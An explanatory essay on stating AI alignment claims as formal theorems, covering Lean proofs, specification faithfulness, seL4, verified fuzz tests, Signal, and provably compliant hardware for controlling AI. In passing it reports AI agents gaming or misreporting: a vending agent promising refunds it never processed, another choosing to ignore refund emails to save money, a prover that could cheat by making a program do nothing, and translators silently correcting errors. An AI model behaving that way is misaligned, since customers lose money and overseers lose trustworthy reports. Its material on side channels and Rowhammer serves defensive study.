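# Which AI alignment claims can be stated as formal theorems

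## What it takes to state a safety claim as a theorem

An alignment claim is a claim that an AI system will behave as the people responsible for it intend, or at least that it will avoid certain kinds of harm. Developers mostly support such claims by testing the system on many inputs, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and for decades computer scientists have used proofs to show that hardware or software has a stated property, a practice called formal verification. A proof requires an exact statement, so before anyone can prove a claim about an AI system, somebody has to write the claim in a language with exact definitions.

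Take a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A language model reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and decides what to pay, and an ordinary program around the model passes its decisions on to a payment service. The shop's owner might want to be sure of the following:

- (a) The agent's program cannot write outside its folder.
- (b) For every input in a defined set, the refund the agent outputs is at most 100 dollars.
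- (c) The probability that a customer loses money is below a stated bound.
- (d) The agent does not intend to deceive customers.

Any English speaker understands these four sentences. How far each can be stated mathematically depends on its individual words and on some mathematical concepts that need explaining first.

### Statements, proofs and checkers

A formal language has exact rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences and which sentences follow from others. A formal statement is a sentence in such a language in which every term either is defined or appears in a list of assumptions. Lean is a widely used formal language. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

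Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, contains a small example of what can go wrong. It offers this line as a candidate for Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's claim was about positive integers. Lean's rules block proofs of false statements, but they allow anyone to write down a false or unintended one.

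A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from definitions, assumptions or earlier steps. A proof checker is a small program, such as the kernel of Lean or Rocq, that accepts a proof only if every step follows those rules. The checker works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

For computer systems, the statement to prove usually has the form M ⊨ P, "system M satisfies property P". P is the specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. M is either the program itself or a mathematical description of the system. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the example of a program whose parts use locks to take turns, with "deadlock free" as P. A proof then shows that the program will never reach a state in which its parts wait for one another forever. Often M satisfies P only in certain environments, so verifiers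 add a description of the environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P. If M is a printer driver, for instance, E might be a description of the operating system.

A proof's trusted base is everything it takes for granted: the definitions, the models of hardware, the checker and the checker's own assumptions. An error in any of these can invalidate a proof in which every step looks correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the false result to a missing check in the kernel that let a user prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A slightly outdated version of a second, independent checker had also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug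 of its own.

Lean now comes with proof checkers that have their own correctness proofs. These checkers reduce what has to be trusted but don't eliminate it. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the correctness proof for one of them assumes the underlying set theory is consistent, and that the compiler and runtime that turn the checker into a working program could still contain bugs.

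Wrong definitions are harder to deal with than faulty checkers, because a second checker can't catch them. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, which were for the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the definitions were right was the proof's success.

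### Three separate questions

People easily confuse three questions about a safety claim: whether anyone can state it formally, whether anyone can prove that statement, and whether the proved statement is the one that matters. They do so partly because mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a statement and for the statement with its proof.

A claim can be stated precisely long before anyone can prove it. Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for some 290 of the results. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed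 that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. A formal statement is faithful if it matches the informal claim it is meant to express, and people who understand both still have to judge whether it does.

The first and last of these questions have become more pressing because proofs now take far less work to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the effort for the 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, as about 20 person-years for 200,000 lines of proof. The method stayed rare because it took so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, noted that it was uncommon in industry even among engineers working on medical devices and aircraft. In 2026 Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million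 lines long, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that a separate tool confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics written in Lean. That November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how other people then rushed to check it.

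For a growing range of claims, the hard part is now writing the right statement, though some true statements will stay too hard to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying so. Miranda (2026), who works in a university lab, reaches much the same view in *Asking the Right Question* and proposes that the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question.

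### From the program to the world

The shop's owner cares about customers and money, and the agent's program touches neither directly. It receives text and sends messages to other programs. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software engineering, worked out how a proof about a program can bear on the world outside it. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic issues better. Their answer fits in a short formula:

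W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, the condition the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification in a narrow sense, a condition on what the machine does at its boundary with the world, where the two share events such as a key press or a switch turning on. W stands for the domain assumptions, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson wrote E, for environment.) The sign ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world.

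Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as his example. The requirement is that the lift car should rise to a floor and stop there. The machine cannot move the car. It can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Four assumptions about the equipment fill the gap:

- When the motor runs with its polarity set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
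- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- After the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches.

The specification is then to set the polarity to "up", switch the motor on, wait for the sensor, and switch the motor off. If the machine reacts at once, the motor stops when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor.

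Suppose the brakes wear and the car now travels 12 inches after the motor stops. It halts 3.75 inches too high, and passengers trip. The software still meets its specification, and the theorem is still true, because it establishes only that R follows if W and S hold. Someone has to check W separately by measuring how far the car travels after the motor stops, and may need to repeat the measurement every year.

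W can also be too weak for any program to meet the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. That requirement is easy to write formally, but ordinary lift equipment can't tell passengers apart, so no specification would guarantee it.

The words in W and R are also hard to define precisely. A formal description of a computer instruction is reliable for practical purposes because engineers have built computers so carefully, but nobody has done this for the rest of the world. Jackson gives "sale" and "payment" as examples of terms that mean different things to different speakers, and a specification for a refund agent is likely to need both. His remedy is to tie each basic term to the world with a designation, which is an informal rule for recognising the thing in question, and to define all other terms from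 those. For example, "Mother(x, y)" might stand for "x is the genetic mother of y", which excludes stepmothers and adoptive mothers. This designation would fail if genetic engineering ever gave a child two genetic mothers, but a designation only has to be good enough for the world in which the system will run.

The lack of an explicit designation can have serious consequences. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. According to Jackson, an explicit designation for "the valve is shut" would have made that mistake harder to make.

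*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also identifies defining the boundary between a system and its environment as a main challenge for AI. That boundary was well defined in the classic successes of verification, such as device drivers. It is poorly defined for a car in rush-hour traffic or a shop agent that talks to the public.

### The refund agent, word by word

In the folder claim (a), the important words already have definitions. The operating system defines files, folders and write operations, and "cannot" means "in no possible run". The formal statement is roughly that, for every run of the program and every write operation in that run, the target of the write lies inside folder F. The author must still decide how to treat links inside the folder that point to files elsewhere, and writes by other programs that the agent starts, but each choice has a few exact options.

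The refund cap (b) is also easy to write: for all x in X, f(x) ≤ 100, where X is the set of inputs and f(x) is the amount the agent outputs on input x. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the statement should cover every amount the agent could output on x. "Refund" has a definition here only because it means a number in a particular field of the output. X also needs an exact definition, such as "all messages of at most 10,000 characters" rather than "all messages that real customers might send".

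Businesses already write rules of this kind. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* shows a refund tool for AI agents with a limit of "$500 or less". The formal version is written in Cedar, a policy language with an exact syntax and meaning. *Cedar* (2024) describes several properties of the language that its designers have proved in Lean. The formal rule requires the amount to be *less than* 500, so a refund of exactly $500 meets the English limit but is forbidden under the formal rule. The formal rule also applies to each request separately, so two $400 refunds to the same customer would both pass. The English sentence doesn't specify whether the shop wanted a cap per payment or per customer.

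The mathematical terms in the loss claim (c), "probability" and "below a bound", have textbook definitions, but a probability needs a set of possible courses of events and a weight for each. For an agent that deals with people, that requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the world model one of the three core components of its approach. Wing points out that nobody wants a property of a learned system to hold for all distributions of data, only for those that real phenomena produce, and somebody has to specify which those are.

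"Loses money" also needs a definition. A customer loses money if the agent charges the wrong card. Perhaps she also loses money if the agent refuses a refund that the law grants her, or pays it so late that her bank charges a fee. Each reading defines a different event with a different probability. The choice would matter for real systems. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a contest in which AI models run vending businesses. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. To measure customers' losses, someone would also have to decide which of the unpaid customers were owed refunds.

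The deception claim (d) depends on the words "intend" and "deceive", and neither has an agreed formal definition that applies to a trained neural network. In an earlier vending trial, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, a Claude model promised refunds it never processed. It also offered to meet customers face to face and described the blazer and tie it would have on, which looks more like confusion than a scheme. In one of the later runs that TechRepublic describes, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Customers went without their money in both cases, but most people would judge the two quite differently.

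The shop could settle for a statement that avoids the hard-to-define words, such as "whenever the agent issues a refund promise through a set form, the program sends a payment order within 24 hours." Every term in that statement already has a definition or could easily be given one. But an agent that always met this condition could still lie to customers about their warranty.

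## Claims about the code and hardware that run an AI system

Of the four claims about the refund agent, the folder claim was the easiest to state, because operating systems already define files, folders and writes. Most claims about the code and hardware around an AI model also use terms that are already defined. A program is written in a language with exact rules, and each processor instruction changes memory and registers according to a fixed rule. Engineers have written the instruction rules for RISC-V, an openly published instruction set, as a mathematical model in Sail, a language made for this purpose. According to the Ethereum Foundation, a dedicated task group maintains this model, and verifiers can translate it into Lean.

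A loose word such as "crash" can be defined exactly, given a program's machine code and a model of the processor. *SafeJIT* (2026), which presents a verified compiler that produces machine code while a program runs, models a Linux process as a sequence of states. Each step either runs one processor cycle or carries out one request to the operating system. The model has no next step from any state in which a real process would crash, so "the program never crashes" means that the program never reaches such a state.

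### The seL4 kernel

The best-known early result concerns seL4, a microkernel that controls memory and which programs may communicate. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour and proved that its C code always does what the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports 23 lines of proof for each line of code. According to Lim, Tu and colleagues in *Pre-QED* (2026), building the kernel took about two person-years, and the proof took ten times as much effort.

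The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that about 600 lines of assembly code were right, and that the hardware worked as described. Later proofs removed some of these assumptions by covering the compiled machine code on certain processors. Others added security properties, including that a program cannot change memory without permission and that information cannot flow between programs that the kernel keeps apart.

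AI agents have done comparable work on xv6, a small operating system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about ten times as much proof per line of code as seL4 needed. The agents proved that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on top of it. They did not prove that one process cannot read another's data, which is the property that matters most for confining an AI agent.

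### From tests to theorems

Klein and colleagues had to write their specification by hand. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided that step by using the fuzz tests that many open-source libraries already include. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random bytes into the library and reports any crash. The project turned these tests into theorems that cover every input up to a size limit. It did so because, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that ordinary defences no longer suffice.

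The pipeline Lim and colleagues describe compiles a library and its fuzz test into a single RISC-V program, with extra checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. It combines this program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and Linux and generates the statement to prove, so nobody writes any part of it by hand. Claude then looks for a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new statement about the patched program for Claude to prove.

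Under this arrangement, an obvious way for the agent to cheat is to make the program do nothing, since it would then never crash. The designers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of every patch.

Claude produced proofs for 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. One program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so random testing is unlikely to find them.

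For one of these programs, the theorem amounts to the following:

- Take this exact executable file.
- Run it on a processor that follows the RISC-V model. (Assumption: the real processor does so.)
- Run it as a single-threaded Linux process, and let the operating system answer each request in any way the Linux model allows. (Assumption: the real system never answers in any other way.)
- Choose any input smaller than 64 MB and any arrangement of memory that the model allows.
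- The program then exits normally, with no invalid memory access and no failed assertion.

Relying on the theorem also requires assuming that Rocq's checker and the computer running it are sound, though this assumption isn't part of the statement. The 64 MB limit narrows the theorem but isn't an assumption, because it can't turn out to be false. Anyone can raise it by generating a new statement and proving that one. The first clause also narrows the theorem, which doesn't cover the different file produced by compiling the same library for another processor.

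That matters because most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different C library while the program is loading, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, citing Anthropic's own caveat. The proofs also leave out programs with several threads. The companies Zellic and V12 have since proved a theorem about a complete run of an x86 program, but they needed more assumptions. The processor must match the one in their test machine, the operating system must never refuse certain requests for memory, and nothing outside the process may interfere with it.

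Lim and colleagues make a more basic objection: a fuzz test uses a library in only one way. In their example, a library lets a program read a block of data in pieces. The fuzz test reads from the block once, and the no-crash theorem holds. But if the block is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares each request with the block's total size instead of with the number of bytes left. A well-behaved program could trigger this bug in a "verified" library. As a remedy, the group has written tests for 29 libraries, and these tests are meant to cover every legal sequence of calls. The resulting theorems are harder to prove, and the group has released them as challenges for other people's provers.

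### Signal's compiled code

A program that never crashes may still leak secrets. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs of properties stronger than not crashing for code from Signal, whose protocol also protects messages in WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance and a team of other agents searches for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

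The proofs cover the handshake in which two people's devices agree on keys and the "ratchet" that keeps replacing those keys. The properties include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of AArch64, an ARM instruction set.

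The program under test was narrower than the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a small command-line program for one-to-one conversations, linked to Signal's library. The proofs leave out key generation, and an attacker who could guess the keys would not need to break anything else. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, published by a VPN review site, reports that the proofs also leave out group chats, the phone apps and side channels.

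Like nearly all proofs in cryptography, these proofs assume that certain basic operations are hard to break. The main analysis covers only attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof, in a more idealised model of cryptography, shows that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) notes that DeepMind's researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. They also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and produced machine-checked proofs that each one violated a security theorem. These proofs are useful evidence about the specifications, because the old bugs would have passed a specification so weak that any program could meet it.

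### Which of these claims bear on alignment

Neither project was about an AI model. But a model can act only through software and hardware, and many plans for controlling AI systems depend on that software and hardware working properly. Four claims matter most, and each has a reasonable formal statement:

- *Isolation of a process.* If two runs of the machine differ only in the data that process A holds, process B observes the same things in both runs. (Computer scientists call this non-interference.)
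- *Integrity of model weights.* Whenever the chip starts to run the network, a cryptographic hash of the weights in memory equals the hash that the developer approved. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file as a kind of fingerprint.
- *Permission checks on tools.* The program carries out a tool call only if the policy permits that call.
- *Tamper evidence.* If the sensor in the chip's casing registers an opening, the chip erases its secret key before it does anything else.

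Each statement falls short in some cases. The refund agent would be useless in complete isolation because it has to send messages to a payment service. The shop therefore needs a list of permitted channels, and the agent could still do damage through those. The hash statement covers only the moment when the chip starts the network, so a later change to the weights would go unnoticed. A permission check can't make up for a flawed policy, as the two $400 refunds showed. The statement about tampering describes what the sensor registers, but its owner cares whether somebody has opened the casing. The valve and its indicator at Three Mile Island had the same gap.

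### Provably compliant hardware

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to use such claims to control powerful AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose "provable contracts", which are formal specifications that must be checked by secure hardware before it allows an action. Hardware that operates under such a contract is called provably compliant. A provably compliant chip might run a program only if the program came with a proof that it met the specification. The chip could also stop working outside a certain area or after a certain date.

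Proofs about code are attractive mainly because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. People could let an untrusted and very capable AI write both the program and the proof, because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how capable the AI is.

The software half of this idea already works on a small scale. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker inside the Linux kernel. Users load small programs into the kernel, each with a certificate of safety that Keel checks. Its developers fed about 64 million corrupted certificates to Keel and to an existing checker. Keel never crashed or hung. The existing checker had several bugs, and a 180-byte certificate could cause a kernel error.

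Claims about hardware are harder to establish, because a proof about a chip applies to a mathematical description of it, which the physical chip may not match. Memory chips, for example, store bits as electric charges. A program that reads one row of memory many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

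In a standard model of an instruction set, memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. A program that changed memory in some other way could therefore break the isolation of a real machine, even though the isolation theorem remained true of the model. A neural network's weights are vulnerable as well. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card and reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80 per cent.

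Side channels cause a similar problem by leaking information through quantities that the model leaves out, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. An instruction set defines the result of each instruction but usually not its duration. If process B can tell what process A is doing by timing its own work, information passes between them even though every value in the model is correct. For this reason, the information-flow proof for seL4 doesn't cover timing.

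Defenders of the proposal can answer that verifiers are free to improve the model, and sometimes that works. The standard RISC-V model leaves out the behaviour of the instruction cache, a small store of recently used instructions. On a real chip, a program that writes new code and runs it at once might run the old code instead. *SafeJIT* adds to the model a record of which bytes have changed, and counts it as a crash if a program runs changed code without first updating the cache.

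Someone could treat Rowhammer in the same way and prove that a system tolerates, for example, any single flipped bit in each block of memory. The proof would then assume that at most one bit flips per block, which engineers can test on physical chips but can't prove. That assumption is especially risky if the chip's owner is the attacker, since he can heat the chip, cut it open or change its power supply. Models of hardware can also contain ordinary mistakes. Verifying xv6 uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the RISC-V model.

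Provably compliant hardware would still be worth having, although it would not provide the absolute guarantee that "provably" suggests. People would have to trust only a few assumptions about physics and manufacturing, and attackers would have to break those assumptions instead of looking for errors in millions of lines of code.

### The verified zlib

A fault beneath the model can also be in software. In 2026 ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. They proved that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. (In a later version, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the user sets the limit.)

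In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested how well formal verification in Lean had kept bugs out of a program. After removing the theorems and documentation so that the code no longer looked verified, kirancodes had a Claude agent attack it. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the application code but two bugs outside it.

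The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that provides every Lean program with basic services such as memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It keeps this number in 64 bits, so the largest possible value is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and anything larger starts again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then n + 24 comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites whatever lies next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then, and a 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger it.

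The other bug was in the part of the program that reads ZIP headers. It accepted the size stated in the header without checking it, so a false size could make the program run out of memory and stop. The agents who wrote the library had proved nothing about this part.

The theorem was true despite both bugs, because they were in code it didn't cover. The runtime was part of the trusted base, and the header reader was unverified. On this evidence, verification works very well where people apply it, but attackers will look for code that hasn't been verified.

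### What correct execution leaves open

Even if the shop had all of these proofs for its refund agent, and the hardware behaved as its model describes, the agent could still turn down every customer who is owed a refund. The shop would know that the weights are the ones the developer approved, that the chip multiplies them correctly, that the program stays in its folder, and that every payment passes the policy check.

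A proof about the code can show that the program correctly reads billions of weights and multiplies and adds them in the required order. The proof holds whether the weights came from careful training or from a random number generator. Ruling out the wrongful refusals would require a proof about the outputs that those particular weights produce.

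## Whether a formal statement says what its author meant

Before anyone can prove that the refund agent never wrongly turns a customer away, somebody has to define a wrongful refusal. If the definition is wrong, the proof will be about something else. A faithful formal statement is true in exactly the situations where the informal claim is true. A proof checker can't test for this, because it receives the formal statement, the definitions and the proof, but not what the author meant.

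Take a program that sorts a list of numbers. An engineer might specify that the output must be in order:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

An engineer might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof of this. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

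She might add that the input and output must contain the same numbers. The program could then turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, because this condition ignores how many times each number appears. The usual specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing as often as before. That is right for plain numbers. But if the shop sorts refund requests by date, it may want requests from the same day to stay in order of arrival, and the usual specification allows a program to shuffle them.

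The engineer knew all along what she meant by sorting, so her mistakes were in translating that meaning into a formal statement. A separate problem is that words such as "harm" may have no precise meaning to translate.

### Why another proof doesn't help

The engineer cannot fully prove that her specification S expresses her intention. She could write a second formal statement of that intention, I, and prove that S and I are equivalent, but she would have no proof that I expresses her intention, and a third statement would leave her in the same position. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means what she wants. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) adds that in most software this judgement depends on how the program deals with the outside world, so it isn't a purely technical matter.

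An AI could translate the formal statement back into English for its author to compare with her original words. This can expose mistakes, but somebody then has to establish that the second translation is faithful too, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026).

No automatic check can fully guarantee that a formal statement says what its author meant, because the check would need its own statement of that meaning, which could also be wrong. People can still be confident in a statement that is plain enough to judge by reading it. Explaining a word raises the same problem, since the explanation uses other words, and in practice people stop once the explanation is plain enough. For example, "the output is an ordered rearrangement of the input" is much easier to judge than 200 lines of sorting code.

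### Translating mathematics into Lean

Much of the evidence about faithful translation comes from mathematics, where AI systems now turn written papers into Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish an easier task, in which the theorem's statement already has a faithful translation and the AI only has to find any Lean proof of it, with the written proof as a guide. In the harder task, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing the meaning. Lean can confirm success only at the easier task. Formalizing a safety claim is the harder task, because the claim usually has no trusted translation yet.

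An AI asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean might write "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would accept a proof of either statement, since both are true. In another example, ChatGPT was asked to write a faulty proof in Lean. The proof was of a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, but it factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

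OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The two proofs differ in places. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also has a different bound for an inequality about pressure and reaches it by a different argument.

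Lean has checked the theorem, so none of this casts doubt on it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude only that Lean has not verified the written argument, and make no claim about whether it is correct. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the solution is right, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Such a mismatch could still matter for safety. If engineers rely on the written explanation of why one system is safe when designing the next, a valid proof of the first system's safety won't protect them from errors in the explanation.

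Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about how hard faithful translation is. They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the least natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist. For example, if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so the remark refers to a number that doesn't exist. A Lean translation can hide this because Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the result.

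The theorem is that, for k of at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether N exists, even if the algorithm can look up answers to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. The proof relies on a known result that polynomials can encode programs. For any program, some polynomial has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. "N exists" then means that the program runs forever on at least one input, which is known to be harder to decide than the halting problem. More complicated definitions of N lead to problems at every level of an infinite hierarchy of difficulty.

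The result applies to a translator that is never wrong and always answers, either with a faithful translation or with "this cannot be translated". It does not cover a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" or, arguably, one that adds "N exists" as an explicit assumption and leaves the proof to someone else. The theorem rules out a perfect universal translator, but it gives little idea of how often a good one will make mistakes on a ten-line specification.

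*FaithformBench* (2026) tested eight AI translators on 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning and on altered versions of them. A faithful translation of a wrong step should also be wrong, but the translators often corrected the error without flagging the change, which the paper calls silent correction. All four models trained specially for translation did this at high rates, while general-purpose models did it significantly less often.

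Tolmach and Klaus discuss one case from this test, the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an assumption that is never true, so the false step became a provable theorem.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, about ten times the rate. Often the system had corrected a student's small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Translators therefore seem least reliable when the original contains a mistake. If the shop's refund policy has a gap and an AI fills it without telling anyone, the proof will be about a policy that the shop's staff don't follow.

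AI translation of mathematics into Lean has improved quickly. In spring 2026 Meta announced Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which it had relied mainly on other AIs to check for faithfulness. Meta's paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been translated, but a Lean user who looked could not find a translated statement without a fatal error. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts have been satisfied with much larger translations that Anthropic and Axiom have since produced.

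### Reading "checked in Lean"

In November 2026 Xena proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them:

- Does the Lean statement say what the author claims?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second kernel agree?

A computer can answer every question except the one about meaning, though it may need to be a powerful one. Xena reports that an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that another succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The question about axioms matters because Lean lets users add their own, including false ones. Checking a proof with a second kernel may add less assurance than people expect. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of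 no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Checking that a formal statement says what its author meant requires a reader who knows both Lean and the subject. One of the papers OpenAI released in October presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The reader may also have a lot of code to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

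Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes Lean-checked results, checked its own 26 files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

Familiar symbols can mislead as well. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, showed that two lines of code can redefine "+" as multiplication and prove "1 + 0 = 0". Lean displays the theorem in that form, and the standard checks find nothing wrong, because 1 × 0 is 0. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Readers can compare such a statement with the version of the Riemann hypothesis that Mathlib's maintainers have checked, but there is no such reference version of "aligned".

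### A definition of "aligned" in Lean

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses Lean to formalise a classic theorem about rational preferences, then defines a structure called "AlignedAIPreferences". Here, a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and an AI's preferences rank the lotteries.

One condition in the structure, named "safetyConstraint", has the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". It requires that for any lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, the AI ranks some lottery q at least as high as p. But every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so q can be p. The condition therefore excludes no AI, not even one that ranks catastrophe above every other outcome.

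Requiring the AI to rank q strictly above p would help, but it would not be enough. Suppose an AI values a great outcome at 10, a catastrophe at 9 and a dull day at 0. It would meet the stronger condition, because it would rank the great outcome strictly above any lottery that risks catastrophe. Yet if it could choose only between the catastrophe and the dull day, it would choose the catastrophe.

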